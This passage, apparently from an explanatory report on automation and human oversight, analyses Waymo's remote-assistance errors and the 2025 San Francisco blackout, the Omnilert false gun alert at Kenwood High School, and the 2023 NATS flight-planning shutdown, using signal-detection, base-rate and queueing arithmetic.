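The best threshold depends on how common active buses are and on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the share of buses with active signals, the expected cost of errors is lowest at

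x = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

The table applies this to an invented helper with a sensitivity of 2.

| Share of buses with active signals | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Active buses missed | False alarms among inactive buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
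| 1% | 1,000 | −0.2 | 1.6% | 56% |

The helper in the third row misses nine out of ten active buses but still makes as few errors overall as possible, because when only 1 bus in 100 is active, an ambiguous picture most likely shows an inactive one. A helper whose employer counts all errors equally has a reason to gradually start answering this way. Waymo scores its helpers on correctness, but did not specify in its letter to Markey whether a wrong "no" counts for more than a wrong "yes".

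Experiments on the prevalence effect show that people do drift this way, though less than the formula predicts. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* on volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images where they had found nothing.

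The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to a clinic's ordinary work, where well under 1% of patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer.

Some of these misses may happen because searchers who say "no" hundreds of times get fast at it and press the button just before they register the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that in harder searches, people still failed to notice many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button for remote helpers, with a pause before the car moves, would therefore be useful and easy to add, but it would not catch every mistake.

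The prevalence effect is a plausible explanation for the Austin answer if the right answer to the bus question is usually "no". If most of the buses that helpers see have their signals on, the effect would push them towards "yes", and something else must have caused the error. Waymo has not published how often the right answer is "yes". The helper may also have seen other cars driving past the bus, which would suggest that its signals were off.

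### What the question left out

The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the helper could not see any signals. Passing a school bus would be lawful only if its signals were off, and being unable to see them is a reason to keep waiting. The NTSB has not reported whether the helper could answer "can't tell".

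The question also doesn't tell the helper what the car will do with the answer. A helper who thinks they are labelling a picture may accept more doubt than one who knows that "No" will send a car past a line of children. It would be safer to ask separately whether the red lights are flashing, whether a stop arm is out, and whether the helper can see the whole left side of the bus. The car could then stay stopped unless all three answers supported moving. This would add a few seconds, which matter very little at a bus stop.

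The last row of the table supports making "stay stopped" the default. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the helper should answer "yes" even on weak evidence. The car would then wait unnecessarily for more than half of all inactive buses, but misses would fall to 1.6%. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and a reader who thinks it too low will want a more cautious threshold. The wait also tends to end on its own, because a bus picking up children folds in its stop arms and drives away.

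Under such a default, the car would need positive evidence to leave, such as the arms folding in or the bus moving off. Waymo could also require two helpers to agree that the signals are off. If each misses 30% of active buses and their errors are independent, both will miss 9%. The real figure would be higher, since both would see the same pictures and glare. The rule would also double the number of helpers needed for these requests.

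A car that waits by default could sit behind an empty parked bus all day, blocking a lane, which is presumably why Waymo's old software gave so much weight to keeping out of the way. The default should therefore apply only where standing still is safe, unlike in San Francisco, where it caused the harm.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But sometimes a car would first request a helper's confirmation that it should go, and wait for the reply. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

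Most of the detail comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Traffic lights start to fail; Waymo's cars cope | Waymo |
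| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests rise well above normal and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo; it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo blocking a fire crew | SFMTA |
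| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without help. That is about two stops per car, though some news reports described it as 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED, for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two cars. The city counted at least four.

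The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. Most of them therefore handled the rare case well, and the problems came from the minority that stopped to request remote help.

The queue for Waymo's emergency services hotline also failed. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The same event had left the cars in need of helpers and the city in need of someone to move the cars.

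In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. Under the industry's classification, a "level 4" vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop without a person's help. Smith argues that a car that waits in the road where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, which covers systems that still need someone to take over. Waymo's cars could pull over, and many did once the company told them to, but some stood at the junction while they waited for an answer.

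### When every car asks at once

Staffing for remote assistance usually rests on the assumption that cars need help at different times. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each sending one request an hour, with each request occupying a helper for one minute. The average number of busy helpers is

requests per minute × minutes per request = (1,000 / 60) × 1 ≈ 17

The number varies from moment to moment. If the requests are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 4. A team of 25 is two standard deviations above the average, so someone will nearly always be free.

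Now the power fails, and every car meets junctions where the traffic lights are out. Each car would send a request every five minutes if it got its answers immediately. The fleet then needs (1,000 / 5) × 1 = 200 helpers, eight times as many as are on duty. The margin of eight people was meant to cover chance fluctuations in requests, and it is far too small when a single cause makes every car need help at once.

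With only 25 helpers, the fleet gets 25 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 40 minutes on average. It spends four of those minutes driving, one being helped and 35 waiting. At any moment about 900 of the 1,000 cars are stationary, even though each helper works as fast as before and gives only correct answers.

Real conditions could be better, because Waymo says its requests take seconds, and its cars often resolve them without an answer. Waymo has not published how many helpers were on duty that evening. Conditions could also be worse, because stalled cars cause congestion, which leads to more confusing scenes and more requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers who answer requests in the order they arrive may then spend their time on cars that cannot move until another one does. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and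 assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone.

Hiring enough helpers for the worst hour would mean paying 175 extra people to be on standby for a power cut. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. A thousand cars at dark traffic lights in one district are sending nearly the same request, and one person could send all of them the answer that the power is out. If this removed nine requests in ten, the fleet would need 20 helpers, which the team of 25 could just about supply. Cars could also pull over before requesting help, or soon after getting no reply, so that they could wait 35 minutes without blocking an ambulance.

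### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was adding a way to mark a region as being without power, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces their requests. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, so an earlier warning could have kept many cars off the road.

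According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. It had initially withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released the figures three weeks later.

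Fewer requests also mean fewer checks by people. Waymo says that its cars now cross dark junctions "more decisively". That is reasonable, because the cars had made 7,000 successful crossings and other drivers know the rule for a four-way stop. The same change would be a mistake for school buses, where the cars were not cautious enough. Each type of request needs its own decision about whether and where a car should wait for an answer.

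In its filing, San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and exercises to test those plans with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. From July 2026, a separate state law required robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. KQED reported that one of the city's supervisors sent a new letter of inquiry in response to a traffic breakdown on 4 July.

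In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the power supply. Waymo says a car that loses contact can drive on and find a place to pull over, but it would not receive a helper's answer or a warning about the blackout.

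## Kenwood High School, 2025: a cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

Waymo's car acted on a wrong answer from a helper in Michigan. Nearly three months earlier, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, had correctly cancelled a gun alert at Kenwood High School within two minutes, but armed police still came to the school.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends from the football team, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The school's security cameras feed a program made by Omnilert, a Virginia company, which searches the footage for objects that look like firearms. It flagged Allen, who was holding a crisp packet. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed.

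| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

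Allen said officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The officers found no weapon. Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026, alleging that officers had handcuffed and searched all four.

The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Uber's operator in Tempe had only 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact. The three people who intervened at Kenwood had ample time, but their decision had no effect on the police.

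### Two texts and a screenshot

Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit, and that the company's monitoring staff looked at the images and forwarded them to the district. Forwarding them was a mistake, but a defensible one, because the monitors are there to remove obvious errors, and discarding a picture of a real gun would be far worse than passing on a doubtful one.

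Fifteen people then received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Only the district's safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. If they validate an alert, they call the police. If they cancel it, district procedure calls for no further action. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

Validating an alert therefore leads someone to make a phone call, while a cancellation only sends another message, which does not prevent anyone who has seen the alert from calling the police. The procedure works only if everyone who has seen the alert also sees the cancellation and understands that it overrides the alert.

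The principal did not see the cancellation notice in time. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the notice, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had cleared the grounds.

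According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), she sent the school officer a screenshot of the footage, and he forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not change when reviewers cancel the alert it came from. The first officer was then responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, a description that mentions neither the software nor the review.

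The police department was in a good position to catch the error, because its representative had helped cancel the alert and ten of its staff had received it. But the precinct's decision to send officers did not depend on the result of the review, so they responded to a threat that another part of the department had already ruled out.

It is less clear whether the principal broke a rule. According to an article reposted by the police union FOP Lodge 4, a district spokesperson said at first that the principal did not know about the cancellation and so had followed protocol by alerting the school officer. A week later, the district said that administrators with concerns would in future contact its head of school safety or its head of schools directly. The principal may well have followed the general rule for a suspected gun without knowing that Omnilert alerts had their own procedure.

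### What the inspector general recommended

The district said it had trained principals and their deputies in person before switching the system on, but the inspector general reported in November 2025 that investigators could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs. Investigators also found that the district loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved.

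The report made three main recommendations:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and police should train on the alert procedures twice a year.

The first of these runs against normal practice. In Maryland, several people receive and follow up each alert "for redundancy", according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Redundancy protects against an overlooked alert, but it has the opposite effect on cancellations. If each of n recipients independently overlooks a given message with probability m, then

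chance that everyone overlooks the alert = mⁿ

chance that at least one person overlooks the cancellation = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose m is 5%. With three recipients, the chance that all of them overlook an alert is about 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least one overlooks the cancellation is 14%. With fifteen recipients, the first chance is practically zero, but the second rises to 54%. Most people who missed a cancellation would not act on the alert, but one call is enough to bring the police.

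The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that month. Training is the weakest of the three remedies, because it relies on a principal remembering a procedure while looking at what she believes is a gun. The app could help more than training if it shows an alert's current status beside the image. None of the recommendations the Banner and WMAR reported would make the police check that status before sending officers.

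Allen's family suspected that the software had singled him out because he is Black. The inspector general reported that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the packet. He or she found no bias, on the grounds that the software examines moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups of people, so comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which the finding does not address.

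### Why nearly every alert is false

A very accurate detector can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if its target is rare enough. Suppose a district's cameras record 10 million scenes a year, and 100 of them show a real gun. The software detects 99% of the guns and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless scenes.

true alerts = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Improving detection to 100% would add only one true alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

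The same reasoning applies to the 90% probability that the software reportedly gave for Allen's packet. That figure depends on how common guns were in the software's training images. If half of them showed guns (an invented share), a score of 90% would mean that such a picture is nine times as likely with a gun as without one. In the district above, the odds of a gun before anyone looks at the picture are 1 to 99,999. The picture raises them to 9 to 99,999, or about 1 in 11,000, so a principal who reads "90%" as the chance that a student is armed will be badly misled.

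The real figures for Baltimore County show a similar pattern. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags required a police call.

The complaint describes the other 99% of forwarded alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. That distinction makes little difference, though, to whether armed officers should be sent.

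The Banner reported that staff received thousands of alerts. Even if there were only 2,000 in two years, the central safety office would have seen nearly three a day, while each of the district's 165 schools would have had about one every two months. The central reviewers therefore had much more experience of harmless alerts than a principal, who receives the alerts for her own building. This is a good reason to leave the decision with the reviewers.

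A stricter threshold would give Omnilert fewer false alarms but more missed guns, the same tradeoff as with Waymo's school buses. The company faces another lawsuit, over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, which alleges that its software was running and failed to identify the gun before the attacker fired. No court has ruled on that claim. A school that wants to detect most visible guns will have to accept many false alerts and have someone sort them from the real ones.

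### "As designed"

Three days after the incident, the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its system had responded as designed.

This is largely true of the software and the reviewers. The software is supposed to send doubtful images to human reviewers, who rejected this one. It would be unfair to judge the product by one false alert, since any such detector produces some.

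The critics object to what happened next. In their complaint, the students say officials deployed the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want a court to bar the district and the police from using the system until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, called for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions and for the district to hold the principal fully accountable, dismissing her if warranted.

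The critics are right that the system includes the route from the alert to the patrol car. A school buys gun detection to bring police when there is a gun and, presumably, to avoid bringing them when there is not. If that route worked as designed, the design was bad. The principal bears some responsibility because she could have checked the alert's status before reporting it. But dismissing her would not improve the design, since her successor would receive the same two texts. Like Uber's operator, she risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

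### Making a cancellation count

An alert should have a single status that everyone consults and only the reviewers can change. Anyone who opened the alert at 7:17 should have seen the word "cancelled" across the image, where enlarging the picture could not hide it. Each alert also needs a reference number, so that a police dispatcher who receives a screenshot or a phone call can look up the current status.

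The cancellation should also follow the same route as the alert. At Kenwood both arrived as texts, but only the alert then went on to the school officer and the precinct. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to verify an alert's status before they send anyone. Verifying the status would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood. Recipients could also be required to acknowledge a cancellation, with a phone call to anyone who has not done so within a minute or two. The reviewers had 11 minutes to reach the principal, which left time for such a call.

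The third rule is that nobody responds to an alert until a reviewer has confirmed it. The simplest way to enforce this is to send alerts only to the reviewers and tell everyone else once the reviewers have decided. The principal would not have received the false alert under this system.

Under this rule, police will arrive later when a gun is real. At Kenwood the review took up to two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the gun had been real and the reviewers had called the police at 7:06, officers might have arrived at about 7:12. A two-minute delay can lead to more deaths once someone is shooting. But fewer than ten of every 1,000 alerts that reach the district need the police. Sending officers to all of them immediately would mean at least 990 unnecessary armed visits to schools, each with some risk that an officer shoots a student.

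Waiting for confirmation is therefore the better rule, provided that the review is reliably fast. A backup reviewer should take over if the first does not answer within, say, 30 seconds, including in the evening. Reviewers can also be wrong, so a principal who disagrees with a cancellation needs a direct line to them that someone answers. Anyone who sees a gun or hears a shot should still call the police immediately, but the principal had only the images that the reviewers had already rejected.

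## UK air traffic control, 2023: a safe shutdown and a slow human recovery

On 28 August 2023, flight-planning software at NATS, the company that runs most air traffic control over the UK, shut itself down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. This kept aircraft safe, but staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, and more than 700,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed. Engineers took nearly four and a half hours to find out what was stopping the software, whereas the reviewers at Kenwood recognised a false alarm within two minutes.

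An independent panel reconstructed the day's events in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator. NATS published its own investigation, which gives more engineering detail and is less critical of the company.

### A valid plan with two DVLs

A flight plan describes an aircraft's route using *waypoints*, which are named points on the map, and air routes that run through several waypoints. Airlines send their plans to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol adds the waypoints that the airline left out and sends both versions to the countries on the route. NATS's software extracts the UK part for its controllers.

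At 8:32 am, the software received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It tried to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace:

1. In Eurocontrol's longer list, it identified the waypoint APSOV as the entry and SITET as the exit.
2. It found APSOV in the airline's original route, but not SITET, because the airline had given only the name of the air route that runs through it. The rules allow this, so the software tried the next waypoint after the exit.
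3. That waypoint, ETRAT, was also missing from the original route.
4. Next came DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The software found DVL in the original route, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

According to this result, the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software could not extract a UK section from such a route, so it disconnected itself from the controllers' system. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

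Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* blamed "an incorrectly formatted flight plan", but the plan followed the international rules and Eurocontrol had accepted it. Duplicate codes are not unusual either, since more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share one. According to the panel, four conditions had to coincide:

- The route included two waypoints with the same code, one before UK airspace and one after it.
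- The later one was close to the exit from UK airspace.
- The airline's original plan named the earlier one but not the later one, which appeared only in Eurocontrol's version.
- The original plan did not name the exit point.

NATS counts the same conditions as six. The flight had operated before, but its exact route varied from day to day, and none of the more than 15 million flight plans the software had processed contained this combination.

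### A check that disappeared in an upgrade

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoints, and its design document included a way to handle them. But the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the code for ignoring duplicates that came before the entry to UK airspace.

In June 2024, after both investigations had ended, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software with the French Bee plan. That version lacked the same step, but a separate check detected that the result was nonsense, so the software passed the plan to a person and kept processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had dropped this check when it rewrote part of the code in 2021, and NATS did not notice because it had never known the check existed.

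NATS and the manufacturer argue that they could not reasonably have found the fault before using the software. NATS tested the 2021 version on over 400,000 flight plans, some with other arrangements of duplicate waypoints. If about one plan in 15 million has the combination that caused the failure, a rate estimated from that single failure, such a test has only about a 2.6% chance of including one. This supports their argument for tests on ordinary traffic. But NATS had written down the rule for duplicates, and a test designed to break that rule might have found the fault with only one plan. The panel accepted that NATS need not read its supplier's code, but recommended that it review how it ensures that suppliers test their software against its requirements.

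### Why the backup failed too

A backup helps to the extent that it can work when the primary system cannot:

chance that both fail = chance that the primary fails × chance that the backup fails if the primary has failed

NATS kept its two systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds. If each broke down for one hour in 10,000, independently of the other, both would be down at once for only one hour in 100 million. But the two systems ran the same software, so a flight plan that stopped one was certain to stop the other, and the backup gave no protection against this kind of failure.

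NATS could have a second team write different software for the backup. It already uses such *software diversity* for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio. For flight plans, it considers the cost of development, integration and safety checks too high. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of another air traffic service that uses it for flight plans. Two teams can also make the same mistakes if they work from the same incomplete specification.

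Setting aside a plan that has just stopped the primary system would be less disruptive, because the backup would never receive it. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup. It had avoided setting plans aside because later messages amend earlier ones, so a missing plan can corrupt later updates. NATS added that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, which made a complete stop the safest option.

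The 2018 version weakens that defence because it did what NATS had told the panel was impractical. NATS's concern about many faulty plans is reasonable, but the software could stop only after several failures in quick succession. Eurocontrol also sends each plan four hours before the aircraft reaches UK airspace, so a person would have had until about 12:30 pm to enter the French Bee plan by hand. After long discussions with NATS, the panel still believed the design should have isolated the plan.

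### What the shutdown protected and what it cost

When the software could not interpret the flight plan, shutting down was better than guessing the route. Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and predict conflicts between them, so a wrong route that looks plausible could be more dangerous than a missing one. The panel found no reports of safety occurrences directly caused by the failure.

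The safe state could not last, however, because the controllers' system held only four hours of flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff had to enter these changes by hand, giving priority to aircraft already in the air.

The software handled about 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, but staff could process only about 60 by hand. NATS had seven terminals for correcting the few plans that the software normally rejected. All the incoming data came from a single printer, and staff had to convert it to another format before typing it in. Like Waymo's remote helpers during the power cut, the manual team was sized for occasional exceptions.

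NATS therefore limited flights across the UK to 360 an hour from 11:00 am, about 75% of expected demand. It reduced the limit to 60 at 12:30 pm and 30 at 1:00 pm, although staff exempted 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely. About 5,600 flights operated that day, roughly 2,000 fewer than NATS had forecast.

The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours affected another 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000 more. Some passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled woman, stranded in Portugal without the wheelchair she had booked, had still not fully recovered several months later. Air traffic safety reports do not count such harm. NATS acknowledges that restricting flights moves some of the risk from the air to the ground.

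### Six hours to restart

NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site and cover 50 to 60 systems each. Level 2 engineers know about five systems in more depth, and Level 3 engineers are design experts. Level 4 is the manufacturer. The panel's timeline shows the problem moving up through these levels.

| Time | Time since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 am | 0:00 | Both systems stop |
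| 8:59 am | 0:27 | Level 1 engineer tries to restart the software |
| 9:06 am | 0:34 | Level 1 first contacts the Level 2 engineer, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 am | 1:40 | Remote options run out; the Level 2 engineer agrees to come in |
| 11:00 am | 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 am | 3:15 | Level 2 engineer arrives |
| 11:53 am | 3:21 | NATS contacts the Level 3 engineer; hardware restarts begin, and all fail |
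| 12:32 pm | 4:00 | Stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 pm | 4:07 | First call with the manufacturer |
| 12:58 pm | 4:26 | Manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the plan |
| 2:27 pm | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 pm | 9:31 | Last restrictions end |

The restarts failed because of a loop between two systems. A messaging system, also made by Frequentis Comsoft, passes plans to the flight-planning software and keeps each plan in a queue until the software confirms processing it. The software had shut down before confirming the French Bee plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the software received the same plan and shut down again.

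Staff had set up a separate queue to hold back new plans and believed that no data was reaching the software, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault. The basic log recorded the time of the failure but did not identify the plan. The Level 2 engineer then drove for an hour and a half through heavy traffic to do a full restart, which could not work while the plan remained in the queue.

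It took the manufacturer's engineers 19 minutes to see from more detailed logs that one message kept arriving and to tell NATS to move it to another queue. They did not yet know why the flight plan caused a failure, but they only needed to keep it away from the software.

A password problem then delayed the restart. ITV News' *Engineer working from home with password issue contributed to massive air traffic* (2024) linked it to the Level 2 engineer's attempts to help from home. The panel mentions the problem but does not say when it occurred. NATS places it after the diagnosis, more than an hour after the engineer reached the site. Staff had started a server that did not hold the password database, so it could not verify the engineer's correct password. This accounted for part of a 26-minute delay. NATS's account is more specific and fits the timeline better, so the problem probably had nothing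 to do with working from home.

### Which delays were design choices

Nobody at NATS chose the traffic on the engineer's route or the unfamiliar error message. The hour of tests before the software returned to live use was deliberate and sensible. But NATS's own arrangements caused much of the rest of the delay:

- **Rosters followed engineering work, not air traffic.** NATS planned no maintenance for the bank holiday, so its Level 2 engineers were on call at home, although airlines and airports called it one of the year's busiest days for passengers.
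- **A full restart required a Level 2 engineer on site.** Level 1 engineers were not allowed to do it alone, and nobody could do it remotely.
- **Each level of support finished its attempts before calling the next.** NATS had set no time limits. People on the incident calls suggested contacting the experts or the manufacturer, but the team kept working on the fault and acted on the suggestion later.
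- **Nobody was in charge of the whole incident.** Managers made decisions jointly, and no single document told engineers which suppliers offered support or how to reach them.

Staff also disagreed about how much time they had. Some expected to need no restrictions until the four hours of stored data had almost run out. The controllers' supervisors knew the data would become unreliable much sooner, and NATS told the panel that restrictions become necessary after about two hours.

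Service resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call with the manufacturer. At that pace, NATS would have had to call by 9:12 am, only six minutes after it first contacted the Level 2 engineer, to avoid the restrictions that began at 11:00. Four levels of support working one after another could hardly have met that deadline. A call at 10:12, when the remote options ran out, might have restored service at about noon, before the two most severe cuts in traffic. But the manufacturer said the NATS engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes, so it might have needed longer if NATS had called at 10:12.

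In its own defence, NATS similarly estimates that without the engineer's journey a solution would have come at 11:23 am, which would still have been too late to avoid restrictions. But on the same assumptions, automatic processing would have resumed at about 12:50 pm instead of 2:27 pm, so passengers would have faced much less disruption.

NATS also warns against calling the manufacturer for every fault. Its own engineers would get less practice, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about automation, and the manufacturer might respond less readily. A time limit would avoid most of these problems. Engineers could keep working on the fault themselves and call the manufacturer whenever both systems have been down for, say, 30 minutes.

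### The price of being ready

NATS estimates that entering 80% of the software's normal load by hand would require about 200 extra staff on standby during the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expects that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified.

Having Level 2 engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. NATS doubts these engineers would keep their skills, because its current engineers develop their expertise by working on projects during normal hours.

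The panel puts the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. If one such failure happened every five years, roughly as long as the software had been in use, the average cost would be £15 million to £20 million a year. That is more than most of the estimated cost range for the extra engineers, but they would have to prevent nearly all the damage to be worth the money. On 28 August, a Level 2 engineer on site from the start would not have had to travel in, but would still have attempted restarts that could not work. The engineers would also help with other failures, so this calculation is not enough to decide whether they are worth the money. It suggests that NATS should first adopt the cheaper measures, such as isolating bad flight plans and calling the manufacturer sooner.

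The panel took a middle position and recommended that NATS match its on-site engineering cover to demand, with more in summer. NATS replied that every summer day is very busy, and that its engineers can be on call at home on public holidays because routine work is paused.

NATS also paid little of the cost. The airlines lost about £65 million, while NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets. A company in that position has a weak financial incentive to pay for faster recovery, even when the spending would benefit airlines and passengers. The panel recommended that the CAA consider stronger incentives.

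### What has changed since

NATS immediately added filters to catch similar flight plans and trained staff to recover quickly if one got through. On the night of 18 September 2023, it began installing a permanent fix, which stops the software from searching for an exit point before the entry point. NATS also began work on time limits for escalation and replaced the conference-call system that had made it hard for airlines to get information.

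The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. They included better engineering cover and software checks, earlier warnings to airlines, and regular joint rehearsals. The panel also criticised the CAA's oversight. The CAA had not audited any of the upgrades to the flight-planning software, including the one in 2021, largely because it judged that a failure would not endanger aircraft. That judgement was correct, but the CAA's method gave little weight to how many flights the manual fallback could support. The panel asked the CAA to consider this capacity in future.

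The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists 32 recommendations as complete or built into continuing work by December 2025. The industry held its first joint exercise in February 2025 and planned to repeat it every year. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) closed the last two recommendations in June 2026.

A recommendation can be marked "closed" before the change it calls for has happened. Some proposals for new laws count as closed because the government has included them in its long-term plans, and the CAA will not decide on NATS's financial incentives until 2028. For engineering cover, the CAA cites a new command structure and revised job roles but does not mention more engineers on site.

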